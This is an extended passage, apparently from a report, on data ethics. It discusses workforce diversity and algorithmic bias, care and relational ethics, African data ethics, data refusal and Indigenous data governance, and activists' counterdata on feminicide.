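Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data produced less biased algorithms, and about a third of that benefit came from engineers working harder when the data were good. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence of this for engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test about gender and careers.

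The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce systematic bias. The technical guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms ended up worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. These results are evidence against expecting self-examination to fix algorithms without much technical training. But the reminder was a one-off, whereas the MIT students spent 120 hours and also learned to analyse data.

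These findings count against the claim that a more diverse workforce will automatically produce less biased models, but they are weaker evidence on race than on sex. The study had more than 100 women but only roughly 20 Black or Latinx engineers (about 5% of the total) across four groups. It could easily have missed a real difference between the Black or Latinx engineers and the others.

The experiment also left out the decisions that matter most to Monroe-White, because the engineers were all given the same target to predict, a score on a mathematics test. None of them could make or avoid a mistake like choosing spending as the health algorithm's target. Standpoint theorists would expect social position to matter more in choosing a target than in predicting it. A better test would give mixed and uniform teams a vague goal, such as finding patients who need help, and compare the targets they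 chose.

Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage of diversity. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially men, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men. If two models have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between the errors is r, then:

variance of the average's error = (1 + r)/2 × variance of one model's error

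Averaging the two models removes only 10% of the variance when their correlation is 0.8, and 30% when it is 0.4. But averaging can't remove a bias that both models share. If both underestimate women's scores by five points, their average does too. To get the benefit, a company would also have to combine its engineers' models, not just hire the engineers and use one person's design.

### Who has to listen?

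Even if minoritised data scientists notice more problems, someone with authority has to act on what they find. The woman in Widder's interviews who asked for a choice of skin colours in virtual reality had noticed a problem, but her team refused. Suppose a more diverse team doubles the chance that somebody spots a harmful label, from 20% to 40%. The chance of a fix then rises from 10% to 20% in a company that fixes half of the problems its staff report, but only from 2% to 4% in a company that fixes one in ten. The same hiring policy does five times as much good in the first company.

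One response is to teach the people who already hold authority. McGee, Hammonds and Monroe-White studied five new university computing courses, run between 2021 and 2023, on how identity affects computing. Students' cultural competence showed a statistically significant improvement, and the researchers see potential for significant gains among white men and other over-represented students. Such gains would help minoritised colleagues who now have to explain a problem on their own, although a manager who fully understands the problem may still refuse to pay for the solution.

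A diverse staff alone wouldn't meet Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science. If a tenant-screening company hires a Black analyst, the analyst still answers to the company and the tenants still have no say. The MIT students avoided part of this difficulty by working with organisations that wanted to campaign with the results. A graduate who joins the screening company will have to persuade a manager whose customers are landlords.

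## What do care ethics and relational ethics add?

A company can hire a more diverse team whose members still never deal with the people its software may score. Care ethicists see that distance as a moral problem. Their theory starts from relationships, dependence and attention to particular people, whereas the principle-based approach starts from general rules and the utilitarian approach from total well-being. Relational ethics adds that people's relationships make them who they are.

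### From Gilligan to Tronto

Care ethics began partly as a criticism of a dataset. According to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg based a six-stage theory of moral development on a 20-year study of 84 boys. Women's judgements tended to fit the third stage, at which people equate being good with helping and pleasing others. Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* that a study of boys couldn't support a universal scale. In her view, the women were reasoning well about relationships and context, which the scale undervalued.

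Many readers took this as proof that women have their own morality. The political theorist Joan Tronto disagreed in *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care* (1987). In the later book *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto points out that working-class people and people of colour also do more than their share of caring, and argues that care can't become a useful political idea while people think of it as women's morality.

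For Tronto, care also implies action. If someone claimed to care about world hunger but did nothing about it, we would think they didn't know what the words meant. Tronto distinguishes four practices of care, each with its own ethical element. *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* uses them to study software that monitors students during exams. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented project by a university that wants fewer first-year students to drop out.

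| Practice | Ethical element | What it involves | At the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Noticing an unmet need | Staff notice that commuters drop out more often |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Making sure that someone meets the need | Someone with control of the timetable takes on the problem |
| Care-giving | Competence | Meeting the need directly | Mentors know how to help |
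| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Observing how the person responds, and judging whether the care was enough | Students say what helped, and staff change what didn't |

A predictive model mainly helps with the first row. *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, a 2026 article on AI caregiving, makes a similar point about sensors that monitor patients. The sensors can make carers more attentive, but they also spread responsibility across designers, clinicians, institutions and regulators.

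### Gray and Witt's five interventions

Joanne Gray and Alice Witt applied care ethics to machine learning in a 2021 article, *A Feminist Data Ethics of Care for Machine Learning*, whose subtitle promises the "what, why, who and how". The what is an ethics of care for everyone who takes part in the machine-learning economy. Cotton and Tatar (2023), in *Caring Trouble and Musical AI*, summarise the rest. Gray and Witt think that vague definitions of AI ethics let people avoid responsibility, which reinforces the imbalance of power between men and women. They therefore specify who should act as well as how, and propose five interventions:

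1. Make representation and participation in the machine-learning economy more diverse.
2. Examine critically how people's social positions affect their work.
3. Keep human beings in the foreground at every stage of building a model.
4. Put accountability and transparency measures into practice.
5. Distribute responsibility fairly.

Accountability and transparency already appear on most lists of AI principles. The fifth intervention is more distinctive because it treats an ethical failure as a failure to do work that somebody should have been doing. But it needs a rule for dividing that work. A labeller, an engineer and a chief executive may all share responsibility for a harmful model, but the labeller has the least power to change it. Responsibility could be assigned in proportion to that power, which would put most of it on the executive.

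Cotton and Tatar tested the framework on Holly+, an AI model of the singer Holly Herndon's voice. Anyone can upload a recording and hear it in a version of that voice. Herndon wanted to decentralise access, decision-making and profits, and an online members' organisation oversees the official works made with the model. Using only public information, Cotton and Tatar conclude that Herndon and the company that helped build Holly+ had already made the major decisions. The members can judge whether a use is fair, but they don't govern how the model develops.

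### Birhane's relational ethics

*Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) begins with a theory of persons. According to Birhane, much Western philosophy treats the person as a self-sufficient individual who observes the world from a distance and reasons about it. Relational thinkers hold that people become who they are through others. This idea is part of the southern African philosophy of ubuntu, and the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti expressed it as "I am because we are". Birhane also draws on enactive cognitive science, which treats knowing as something people do together, and on Collins, who distinguishes "book learning" from the wisdom people gain by living under oppression.

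On this view, a row in a spreadsheet leaves out much of what makes a person who they are. A student's record may show three missed classes but not the sick grandmother who needed a lift to hospital.

Birhane calls ethics a habit rather than merely a methodology. A team can complete a method and move on, but what a society considers fair changes, so Birhane wants definitions of bias and fairness to stay partly open to revision, and denies that this is relativism. A team with this habit would continue after the launch audit to ask whom its system harms.

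Birhane also gives priority to the people a system harms most, and explicitly puts their needs ahead of solutions that benefit the majority. This is partly because Birhane thinks these people are better placed to recognise the harm. That is often plausible, but no patient could have noticed the health algorithm's racial bias from their own care. Obermeyer's team found it in thousands of records, the kind of distant statistics that Birhane ranks below experience. Birhane accepts that some harms may be invisible to both communities and designers, and leaves open how to find them.

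### Should the university predict who will leave?

Birhane wants data scientists to put understanding ahead of prediction. Suppose the university has 1,000 first-year students, 200 of whom commute on a bus that arrives after their nine o'clock class has started. The drop-out rate is 30% among the commuters and 10% among everyone else. The university has enough mentors for 200 students and, based on a model's output, assigns them to the commuters. Without help, 60 commuters would leave. If mentoring persuades a quarter of them to stay, the university keeps 15.

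A university that followed Birhane's advice would first ask why commuters leave. If the late bus explained the whole difference, starting the class at ten would cut their drop-out rate to 10% and keep 40 more students. The problem was in the timetable, but the model treated it as a characteristic of the students.

But commuters may also work longer hours or have less money. If the bus explained only a quarter of the difference, the later start would keep 10 students, and mentoring would do more good. Staff would need to talk to commuters and then, ideally, try the later start with some classes before others. A university that wants to understand the pattern may therefore need more statistics than one that buys a model.

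Birhane also treats prediction as an act that changes the people it describes. Lecturers who see an "at risk" label might expect less of a student, who might then do worse, or they might offer more help. The university would have to find out which happens, or avoid the question by showing the label only to mentors.

Birhane also argues that machine learning becomes less reliable as social problems become more complex, and cites a 2020 study led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik. In it, 160 teams used 15 years of data on American families to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction. None predicted them very accurately. The study is good evidence about those six outcomes, but it doesn't establish a general rule. The better argument doesn't depend on such a rule, because even correctly predicting every commuter's departure wouldn't make a late bus run on time.

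### The African data ethics framework

Writers on technology often use ubuntu to stand for African thought in general. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025), in *African Data Ethics*, drew on a much wider range of work. They analysed 50 documents from African philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and research on human-computer interaction. Teanna Barrett, the lead researcher, started with an anthology of African philosophy, searched academic databases and asked other scholars for recommendations. She marked passages that expressed ethical principles relevant to data science south of the Sahara, and grouped them into themes. The result was 19 minor principles under six major ones:

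- Challenge power asymmetries, both those left by colonialism and those within African countries.
- Assert data self-determination, so that Africans lead the work and control their data.
- Invest in local data institutions and infrastructure, including informal groups.
- Use communalist practices, such as consensus and reciprocity.
- Centre communities on the margins, including rural people, women and the young.
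- Uphold the common good.

Barrett and colleagues describe their work as an introduction to the debate, not a systematic review. Barrett is a Jamaican-American who reads only English, and the whole team works at US institutions. African practitioners have yet to evaluate the framework.

Self-determination is so prominent because of the critique of colonialism. Colonisers used Enlightenment ideas about reason to portray Africans as incapable of reasoning, and many of the documents connect this to the way global data ethics ignores African thought. They also compare foreign companies' use of African data and labour to the colonial extraction of raw materials. A third complaint is that African researchers accept unfair terms to get the foreign computing resources they need. Masakhane, a collective that builds datasets and models for African languages, responds by training its own contributors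 and banning "parachute research", in which outsiders collect what they need and leave.

Barrett and colleagues also criticize African governments. They report that Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe have used technology from Chinese companies to watch their own citizens. So data can stay under African control and still serve an authoritarian state.

Communal ideas of personhood shape how the framework treats privacy and harm. If people become persons through others, data about one person also concerns their community. The framework therefore recommends data trusts and community management of data. This view of data fits Kasy's example of the insurer that learned about people from other people's records. In many African societies, harm also includes neglecting one's obligations. That could include failing to publish data, such as the data on the children's deaths in Detroit.

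Barrett and colleagues report that some African philosophers think helping others makes someone more of a person. A society that took this literally might give less standing to people who can't contribute much, or who refuse to. The framework guards against that with a separate principle that everyone has dignity just by existing and being connected to others.

### Where it differs from feminist data ethics

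Barrett and colleagues compared their 19 minor principles with seven other frameworks. Klein and D'Ignazio's *Data Feminism for AI* and Monroe-White's emancipatory data science each covered ten. A pair of frameworks that includes principles for Indigenous data governance was the closest match, with 13. Two mainstream sets of AI principles covered 11 each, one more than either the feminist or the emancipatory framework.

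This doesn't mean that the mainstream lists are closer in spirit, because a count of topics gives a vague promise of social good the same weight as a demand for compensation. Barrett and colleagues say that other frameworks usually leave the common good abstract, while African writers want material repair. One researcher did the coding, and the checklist consisted of the African principles, so ideas found only in data feminism, such as questioning binary categories, couldn't add to its score.

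Under both the African and feminist frameworks, data work should shift power, value local knowledge and benefit the people who supply the data. The African framework puts more weight on harmony and building institutions, and treats women as one of several marginalized groups. It also includes remote and rural communities, which matter a great deal in Africa but are not mentioned in any of the seven other frameworks.

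African feminists find that last point too general. In a 2023 report for the feminist organisation Pollicy, Amber Sinha and Bobina Zulfa argue that African women face several kinds of domination at once. Rosebell Kagumire lists patriarchy, race, sexuality and global imperialism. On this view, designers should start from African women's needs because their experience of these combined forms of domination reveals what other oppressed groups need too. That experience may reveal some of those needs, but a herder without electricity could have others.

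The two approaches can conflict more sharply over custom. Barrett and colleagues cite the Igbo concept of *omenala* (customs and traditions) to suggest that data governance should fit existing social structures. They also say that patriarchy is prevalent in many African societies. If a village's elders are mostly men, a health project that follows custom may let men decide what happens to women's medical data.

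Having a woman in charge isn't enough either. BACE, a women-led African company, collected images of local faces so that its identity checks would work for Black users in Ghana. Barrett and colleagues welcome the local leadership but ask whether the community wanted the product, which served financial institutions.

### Can care be emancipatory?

Care often involves an unequal relationship, such as a parent's with a small child. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* lists the charge that care ethics is a "slave morality", meaning that it praises habits people learned through subordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics* says feminist approaches are intended to undermine women's subordination. Someone who admires a daughter for giving up her job to nurse her father, but never asks why her brother kept his, praises care without challenging that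 subordination.

Care can also be paternalistic. The university's mentors might track students' attendance and phone them every week for their own good. Tronto's fourth element offers some protection, because mentors must pay attention to how students respond. But the mentors still judge whether the care was enough. Under Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science, the students would decide whether anyone tracked them.

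Tronto makes care political by asking who does the caring, who gets it and who can leave it to others. In an interview, Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024) discuss how this theory grew out of activism. Tronto belonged to a branch of the National Organization for Women in Maine that also worked on peace, race and class. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) applies a collective idea of care to data labelling through workshops in which people annotate data together. Annotating together changes the labeller's position more than a kinder supervisor would, provided the group can also change the categories.

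Care ethics does have an advantage when people can't make decisions for themselves. Agostinho applies it to digitised colonial archives and warns that algorithms now learn from images that circulate online. The people in a colonial photograph are dead. Descendants may speak for them, but an archivist who finds none still has to choose whether to publish the picture, and a rule that leaves the decision to the people in it doesn't help.

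Scale is a harder problem. For *Feminist Data Studies*, Koen Leurs worked with 84 young Londoners, who chose which data to share. A researcher can get to know 84 people, but nobody can get to know the millions of people a large company scores. The company could give local staff enough time to talk to people and the authority to override their scores. That would cost more, and two people with the same problem might get different answers.

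### When two groups need different things

Moving the university's class to ten might help commuters but hurt students with young children, who have to leave by early afternoon. Suppose the later start would keep 40 commuters from dropping out but cause 15 of the 20 student parents to drop out, when all 20 would otherwise have stayed. The university would keep 25 more students overall. But each parent has far more at stake, because the change raises a parent's risk of dropping out by 75 percentage points and lowers a commuter's by 20.

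A care ethicist would first look for a way to meet both needs, such as a second class or a recording. This is good advice that a team comparing only totals could miss. But if the university can afford just one class, attentiveness and responsiveness don't determine whose need comes first. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* cites the view that care ethics is a perspective from which to begin theorising, not a ready-made theory. Many care ethicists accept that care ethics covers only part of morality, so they can use a theory of justice to rank the two needs.

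Birhane's priority for the people most affected does imply protecting the parents here. The answer is less certain if the commuters are poorer, because then the parents would lose most from the change but the commuters were worse off to begin with.

Barrett and colleagues contrast the consensus recommended in the African framework with European majority rule. Elders talk until everyone agrees on a decision that most of them favour, that serves the common good and that fits each person's morals. Under this approach, 200 commuters couldn't simply outvote twenty parents. But either side could hold out, and delay would suit the parents because the class would stay at nine while the talks continued.

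## When should data not be collected or a system not be built?

The student parents could hold up a new timetable by withholding their agreement. People can also withhold their data, and a researcher or engineer can decline to collect the data or build the system. Feminist writers on data call this refusal when it is a deliberate ethical and political act, so not using a technology doesn't count by itself. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025), a study of older Korean immigrants, attributes some of their non-use to designs that excluded them because of language. It does count it as refusal when they choose to bypass recommendation algorithms and send each other links on a messaging app.

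### What the Manifest-No refuses

Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia led the drafting of the *Manifest-No*, and their eight co-writers worked at universities in the United States, Canada and Britain. It has a ten-point version and a longer one with 32 points. Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues (2023) reprint the longer version in *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* and apply it to their own work. Each refusal comes with a commitment, which gives readers who accept it something to do.

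In the third point, the writers refuse the use of data about people "in perpetuity" and commit to laying data to rest when they no longer serve the people they describe. Most organisations keep old data because storage is cheap and the data might turn out to be useful. *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (Zong, 2024) follows photographs that people began posting on Flickr in 2004. Yahoo bought the site in 2005 and, about a decade after the site's launch, put 100 million of the photographs into a public research collection. In 2019 IBM published about a million of them as a dataset for face recognition. People who chose a sharing licence in 2004 could not have given informed consent to that use.

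Tonia Sutherland applies the third point to the dead. Archives are digitising the records of Atlantic slavery, often with the slaveholders' descriptive terms, and scholars mine these records for data. Sutherland argues that this turns enslaved people into raw material a second time, and asks readers to let the dead rest in peace. Monroe-White, by contrast, recommends a slave-trade database to students as liberatory. The Manifest-No's test, whether data serve the people they describe, can't easily settle the disagreement, because those people can't answer and their descendants may disagree. Sutherland also asks scholars to treat the records critically and with care, which a good course could do.

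The eighth point of the Feminist Data Manifest-No rejects work "about" minoritised people and commits to working with and for them, by consent. T.L. Cowan and Jas Rault, who co-wrote it with eight others, had permission from the collector, the photographer and their universities' ethics boards to put a collection of queer and trans cabaret material online. They kept it offline because they didn't have consent from everyone named or pictured, and couldn't trace some of them. Such a strict rule protects people who never expected a worldwide audience, but it also keeps performers who would have liked to be remembered out of sight. The same rule for hospital records would have stopped Obermeyer's team from studying the health algorithm until they had found a way to work with thousands of patients.

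The ninth point asks for "no" to be a real option online, and acknowledges that some people can't refuse safely. Cowan compares cookie notices to a school bully who lets you choose between handing over your lunch with the bag and handing over just the lunch. A website that followed this point would have to work properly for people who decline tracking. If it lives on targeted advertising, it would then have to charge readers or earn less, so somebody would still pay for the "no". (The longer version also adopts the definition of consent that Klein and D'Ignazio later proposed for AI.)

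### Where the idea comes from

The anthropologist Audra Simpson is a Mohawk from Kahnawake, a reserve in southern Quebec. In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) describes studying who counts as a member of the community, the question that most divided it. For over a century, Canadian law took Indian status from women who married non-Indian men and gave it to white women who married Indian men. When Canada changed the law in the 1980s, Kahnawake adopted its own membership code, which required 50% Indian ancestry.

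Simpson interviewed a man who had lived in the community all his life but wasn't on its membership list. He kept saying that "no one seems to know" about the rules. Simpson was sure that everyone knew, and took him to mean that they should stop discussing it. The article therefore omits the details of his situation and of Simpson's own. Simpson decided what to publish partly by asking "Can I do this and still come home?" and whether it would help Mohawk sovereignty.

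Outsiders had long used accounts of Indigenous people to justify taking their land, so Simpson had good reason to be careful. But the man said he wanted to know more and that people gave him vague answers. If he meant it, the silence that protected Kahnawake from outsiders also made it harder for him to challenge a rule that kept him from standing for its council.

In *R-Words*, Tuck and Yang (2014) turn Simpson's practice into a general criticism of social science. They argue that researchers invite oppressed people to speak mainly about their pain, that universities don't deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be the intervention a problem needs. They say it probably isn't when, for example, the researcher already knows what the findings should be, or the people the study is meant to convince are completely closed to hearing them.

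This advice is practical, but a team can easily misjudge who is closed to evidence. The health algorithm's manufacturer had a commercial reason to ignore Obermeyer's findings, but it helped correct the label.

Benjamin (2016), in *Informed Refusal*, applies the idea to medicine and technology. Doctors seeking informed consent give people information in order to get permission. Benjamin wants institutions to give the information expecting that people may say no. In one case, a grandmother called Sethe Hart turned down every study that a sickle cell clinic proposed for the granddaughter she was raising. Staff worried about families' "trust", but Benjamin asks whether the clinic had earned it. Hart also planned to replace the girl's prescribed inhaler with daily walks. Refusing a treatment that a child needs is riskier than refusing an experiment, and Benjamin does not treat refusal as good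 in itself.

### Opting out and expert vetoes

Someone who opts out chooses from the options a data collector provides. After the public learned of IBM's face dataset, the company offered to remove photographs on request. But it wouldn't tell people whether they were in the dataset, and they had to identify each picture themselves. People in Illinois instead sued IBM together for $5,000 each, which Zong counts as a collective refusal.

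Zong also describes how, if Black people opt out of face datasets more often than others, facial recognition software may become even less accurate for them, but if they stay in, they help improve a system that police may use on them. Neither choice lets them say that the police shouldn't have the software.

Experts can sometimes oppose a system on other people's behalf. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began testing DNA, hair and nails to check whether people who claimed asylum as Somalis really came from Kenya. The tests were officially voluntary, but caseworkers could hold a refusal against the applicant. Benjamin calls this kind of choice coercive. Refugee advocates protested, and geneticists pointed out that genes don't follow national borders. Benjamin thinks the project would probably have continued without these "secondhand refusals", but wants the people being tested to be able to object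 for themselves.

If a test became accurate, a geneticist who had objected only to its inaccuracy would have no further objection, but an asylum seeker might still object to having to provide a fingernail sample to prove their life story.

### Data protection as a limit on power

Opting out is familiar partly because data protection law focuses so much on individual choices. Theilen, Baur and colleagues, in *Feminist data protection*, point out that the law began with a broader purpose. In 1970 the German state of Hesse, which was planning large public databases, passed the first law to use the term "data protection". A 1972 report for the German interior ministry said protection was necessary because whoever processes data has power over the people described. It was concerned with harm to society as well as to individuals, and particularly to minorities.

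Theilen and colleagues want feminists to recover this idea. They also argue that people should oppose some technologies outright, and warn that more accurate face recognition could harm marginalised groups when police use it to watch them.

Whether less data means less domination depends on who is withholding it and from whom. Feminists have long complained that men use privacy to hide abuse of their families. India's Supreme Court acknowledged this when it recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 2017, and answered that women also need privacy to protect them from abuses such as forced sterilisation by the state. An employer that won't publish what it pays men and women is also withholding data.

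### Comparing two refusals

Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, write from the standpoint of people who refuse to give institutions their data. They treat refusal as a kind of design because refusers try to rearrange a system. They compare refusals on four dimensions: autonomy, time, power and cost. The table applies these dimensions to two cases from Zong's thesis. In 2014 the sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to keep companies from learning about her pregnancy. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to bar its own agencies from using face recognition.

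| Dimension | Vertesi's pregnancy | San Francisco's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: whose interests does it protect? | One family's | Those of anyone the city's agencies might identify |
| Time: does it react to harm or prevent it? | It prevents collection | It prevents future use |
| Power: what does it change? | The family's habits, but not the companies' | What the city may buy and use |
| Cost: what do refusers give up? | Money, time and some relationships | Long effort by campaigners and lawmakers |

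Vertesi paid in cash, built a phone from open-source hardware and ran the family's own servers. She asked relatives not to mention her children online, and the family "unfriended" one who hadn't realised that companies can read private messages. Few people have the skill or time to do all this, and it protected nobody else. The ban protects people who have never heard of it, though it doesn't apply to shops or other cities.

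Zong wonders whether any refusal could be collective, preventive and powerful at once while placing little burden on those who refuse. The framework helps find such gaps, but its cost dimension mainly covers the refusers and those close to them. If face recognition would have solved a robbery in San Francisco, the ban also harms the victim, and a city should count that harm.

### Giving a community a lasting say

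A city can pass a law, but most communities have no such power over their data. The CARE principles try to give it to Indigenous peoples. Sutherland and colleagues explain that networks from Australia, New Zealand and the United States formed the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019 and proposed the principles as its first project. The alliance was responding to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles ask for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Those aims make sharing easier without asking whether the people described want it. CARE adds four conditions:

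- Collective benefit: the community as a whole should gain from the data.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern how others collect, share and use data about them.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should be able to show how they support the community.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later reuse.

Authority to control differs most from an ordinary consent form because it continues after people first agree. The Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to an Arizona State University researcher for a study of diabetes. Tuck and Yang report that the researcher and her students also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins, and that the samples led to more than two dozen publications. Some of the findings contradicted the tribe's own knowledge about its claims to land.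 Years later the Havasupai found out, won a settlement and took the blood home. With authority to control, they could have decided whether to allow the additional research before it began.

Principles about data are easier to enforce when a community holds the data itself. In 1998 First Nations in Canada adopted a similar set of principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. They used it to design and run their own national health survey, which now informs health policy. Rejecting outsiders' research therefore led to more useful data. But Zong notes that some Canadian laws still conflict with OCAP.

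### Being counted as San

D'Ignazio and Klein call it a "paradox of exposure" when the people who would gain most from being counted are also most endangered by it. The San of southern Africa are in this position with genetic research. In 2010 *Nature* published a study of the genomes of four Khoisan people and Archbishop Desmond Tutu. The participants had consented in writing or on video, and three ethics committees had approved the work. But the researchers never approached the San's councils. The councils' leaders objected to the label "hunter-gatherers" and to asking people without schooling to consent to such a complex project.

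In 2013, Benjamin attended a workshop where San council members met other genetic researchers. One council member said that medicine from their clinic often made people worse, and the two sides tentatively agreed that this might be because doctors knew too little about San genetics. The council members also asked whether researchers would publish the share of San with HIV, since this figure could stigmatise everyone in the group, including those who had never given a sample. The researchers said they couldn't control how others used the data after publication.

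An example with invented numbers can show how safeguards would change the balance between benefit and harm. Suppose a clinic serves 1,000 San people, and a genetic test would identify the 60 for whom a common drug is dangerous. If the clinic shares the data for any research, the chance that someone uses them in a way that harms the group is 10% each year. If the clinic limits the data to choosing medicines, the chance is 5%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one harmful use is 65% without the limit (1 − 0.9^10) and 40% with it (1 − 0.95^10).

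| Arrangement | People protected from the drug | Chance of harmful use over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data for any research | 60 | 65% |
| Keep them only for choosing medicines | 60 | 40% |
| Same limit, and delete after one year | 60 | 5% |
| Collect nothing | 0 | 0% |

Deleting the data helps most here because the danger grows over time. It works only if nobody has made a copy, and patients would need to keep a record of their own results. The clinic would also have to retest everyone when a new drug arrived. Collecting nothing looks worst for the 60, unless the clinic can protect them without genetic data by switching all its patients to a safer drug.

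Community control has no row because it determines who chooses among the rows. The San might accept the 65% risk for research they badly want, or reject even a 5% risk after their experience with *Nature*. They could also order deletion as soon as something went wrong.

But some council members feared that people were falsely claiming to be San to benefit from newly recognised rights, and asked whether a genetic test could show who was San. The researchers said it couldn't. If it could, a council might have used medical samples to exclude people, much as Kahnawake used ancestry. Limits on how data may be used should therefore bind the community's leaders as well as outsiders.

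### What refusal leaves unmeasured

The main objection to refusing to provide data is that it can hide the injustice it is meant to oppose. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the health algorithm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. If all the Black patients had declined to give their race, the algorithm would have treated them just as badly and nobody could have proved it. An institution that wants to avoid scrutiny may welcome such refusals.

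Refusal is easiest for people who have alternatives. According to Zong, citizens can decline a face scan at American airports but non-citizens can't. *Data Leverage* (2020), which proposes that the public withhold data to pressure technology companies, warns that such campaigns could mostly benefit groups that already benefit more from technology. It also cites research showing that only a minority of people who deleted an app tried to close their account or remove their data. When some people do leave, a company may look for others who can't easily say no. Zong's example is Google seeking face data from homeless people.

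One response is to collect data about the powerful instead. Sutherland and colleagues describe Pollution Reporter, an app that an Indigenous-led laboratory designed for people living near an oil refinery in Ontario. It tells them which pollutants the refinery releases and how these can affect their health, and lets them send reports to the environment ministry. The app collects no data about residents. This puts the company under scrutiny instead of them, but the app can't show how many residents the pollution has made ill, which a court might ask.

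Another reply is that communities often don't need a dataset to know that something is wrong. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) studies housing-justice movements and argues that refusing to treat data as the only real knowledge can help activists act on their own values. Tenants can know from experience that their landlord ignores repairs, but experience alone wouldn't have revealed the health algorithm's bias. The objection is therefore strongest for harms that appear only when someone compares many records, and weakest where officials already know about a harm and have done nothing.

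To address inequality, Benjamin wants institutions to protect people who refuse, so that the most vulnerable don't have to take the risk alone. A rule that caseworkers must ignore a declined DNA test would help an asylum seeker more than encouragement to refuse. Groups can also take on the burden for individuals. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued Los Angeles police for records of the people and neighbourhoods on their predictive-policing lists, which would have been hard for anyone on a list to do alone. The coalition opposed the police's data collection but still produced evidence about it.

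### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Recent attempts to stop data systems have had mixed results. In June 2025 Austin, Texas, let its automatic number-plate reader programme lapse after residents and civil-liberties groups objected, partly because they feared immigration authorities would get the data. This came close to the San Francisco model because the refusal was collective and ended the city's own use of the readers.

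In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft employees had protested for months, and the company had dismissed several of them. The cutoff was a secondhand refusal in Benjamin's sense, because the Palestinians had no way to refuse. It ended part of Microsoft's role, but the unit could take its data to another company.

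It can also be hard to tell whether refusal caused a project to be dropped. In February 2026 the doorbell-camera company Ring dropped a plan to let police request footage from its customers through Flock Safety, a surveillance company. Customers had protested loudly, but Ring said only that the work would take more time and resources than it had expected.

Meta went ahead with its plan to train AI on the public posts of adults in the European Union despite organised opposition. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the plan, but the court refused in May 2025. Users could fill in a form to object to the use of their own posts, but Meta could still use a photograph of them that a friend had posted publicly.

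## What happened when activists built their own datasets and models?

Refusal doesn't help people whom nobody counts. Some of them instead gather counterdata, data that civil society collects where official data are missing, wrong or disputed. The best-documented case is the work of activists who count murdered women, mostly in Latin America. Since about 2020, a collaboration called Data Against Feminicide has studied these activists and built software with them. Its leaders are D'Ignazio, Helena Suárez Val, who runs the monitoring project Feminicidio Uruguay, and Silvana Fumega, a specialist in open data.

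### Why official counts fail

Femicide is the killing of women for reasons related to gender. Latin American activists and scholars introduced the term *feminicidio*, or "feminicide", to include the state's role when it neglects such killings or is complicit in them. *Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) cites a United Nations estimate that 87,000 women were intentionally killed worldwide in 2017, nearly 60% of them by partners or relatives.

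To establish that a killing was a feminicide, someone has to record more than the cause of death, including how the killer knew the victim and whether he had attacked her before. According to *Understudied and underaddressed*, an article on gaps in femicide research, 133 UN member states report homicides by the victim's sex, but four in ten killings of women lack the details needed to classify them. If a country has enough detail to classify 600 of 1,000 killings of women, and 300 of those 600 are feminicides, the true total could be anywhere from 300 to 700.

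Some countries have no legal category for feminicide, and official data in the European Union tend to cover only killings by intimate partners. According to the Spanish government's open-data site, datos.gob.es, police and courts with unconnected computer systems count some cases twice and miss others.

The Mexican scholar Julia Monárrez Fragoso documented 442 killings of women and girls in Ciudad Juárez between 1993 and 2005, when national statistics left out the reason for a murder and the relationship between killer and victim. Collecting this information can be difficult, because a killer's motive is sometimes hard to establish and people disagree about definitions, but if one scholar could document these killings, the government could at least have tried.

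### How activists find and record cases

*Data activism against feminicide*, a policy brief from Queen Mary University of London, counts more than 180 initiatives that produce data on gender-related violence. Much of the work is voluntary and emotionally draining. Dawn Wilcox, an American nurse, began a national list in 2016. In *Women Count USA*, she explains that existing US data were fragmented, incomplete or missing. KFF Health News' *‘These Women’s Lives Mattered’* reports that she spends dozens of hours each week searching the internet for news stories.

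Activists who record killings of women usually start from news articles. They copy details such as the victim's age and the killer's relationship to her into a spreadsheet, then publish the results as reports, maps or open databases. A geophysicist in Mexico maps cases this way, and *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies, reports that the map showed that official figures were too low. Suárez Val calls the practice "strategic datafication" because activists turn deaths into data for a purpose, such as a report to a state institution or a social media campaign.

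Journalists miss many killings, and their reports may blame the victim, misgender her or leave out her race. A count based on news also depends on how well people search. If a group finds 100 cases by hand one year and 130 with new software the next, killings may not have risen. The group would have to run the software on the earlier year's news before claiming a trend.

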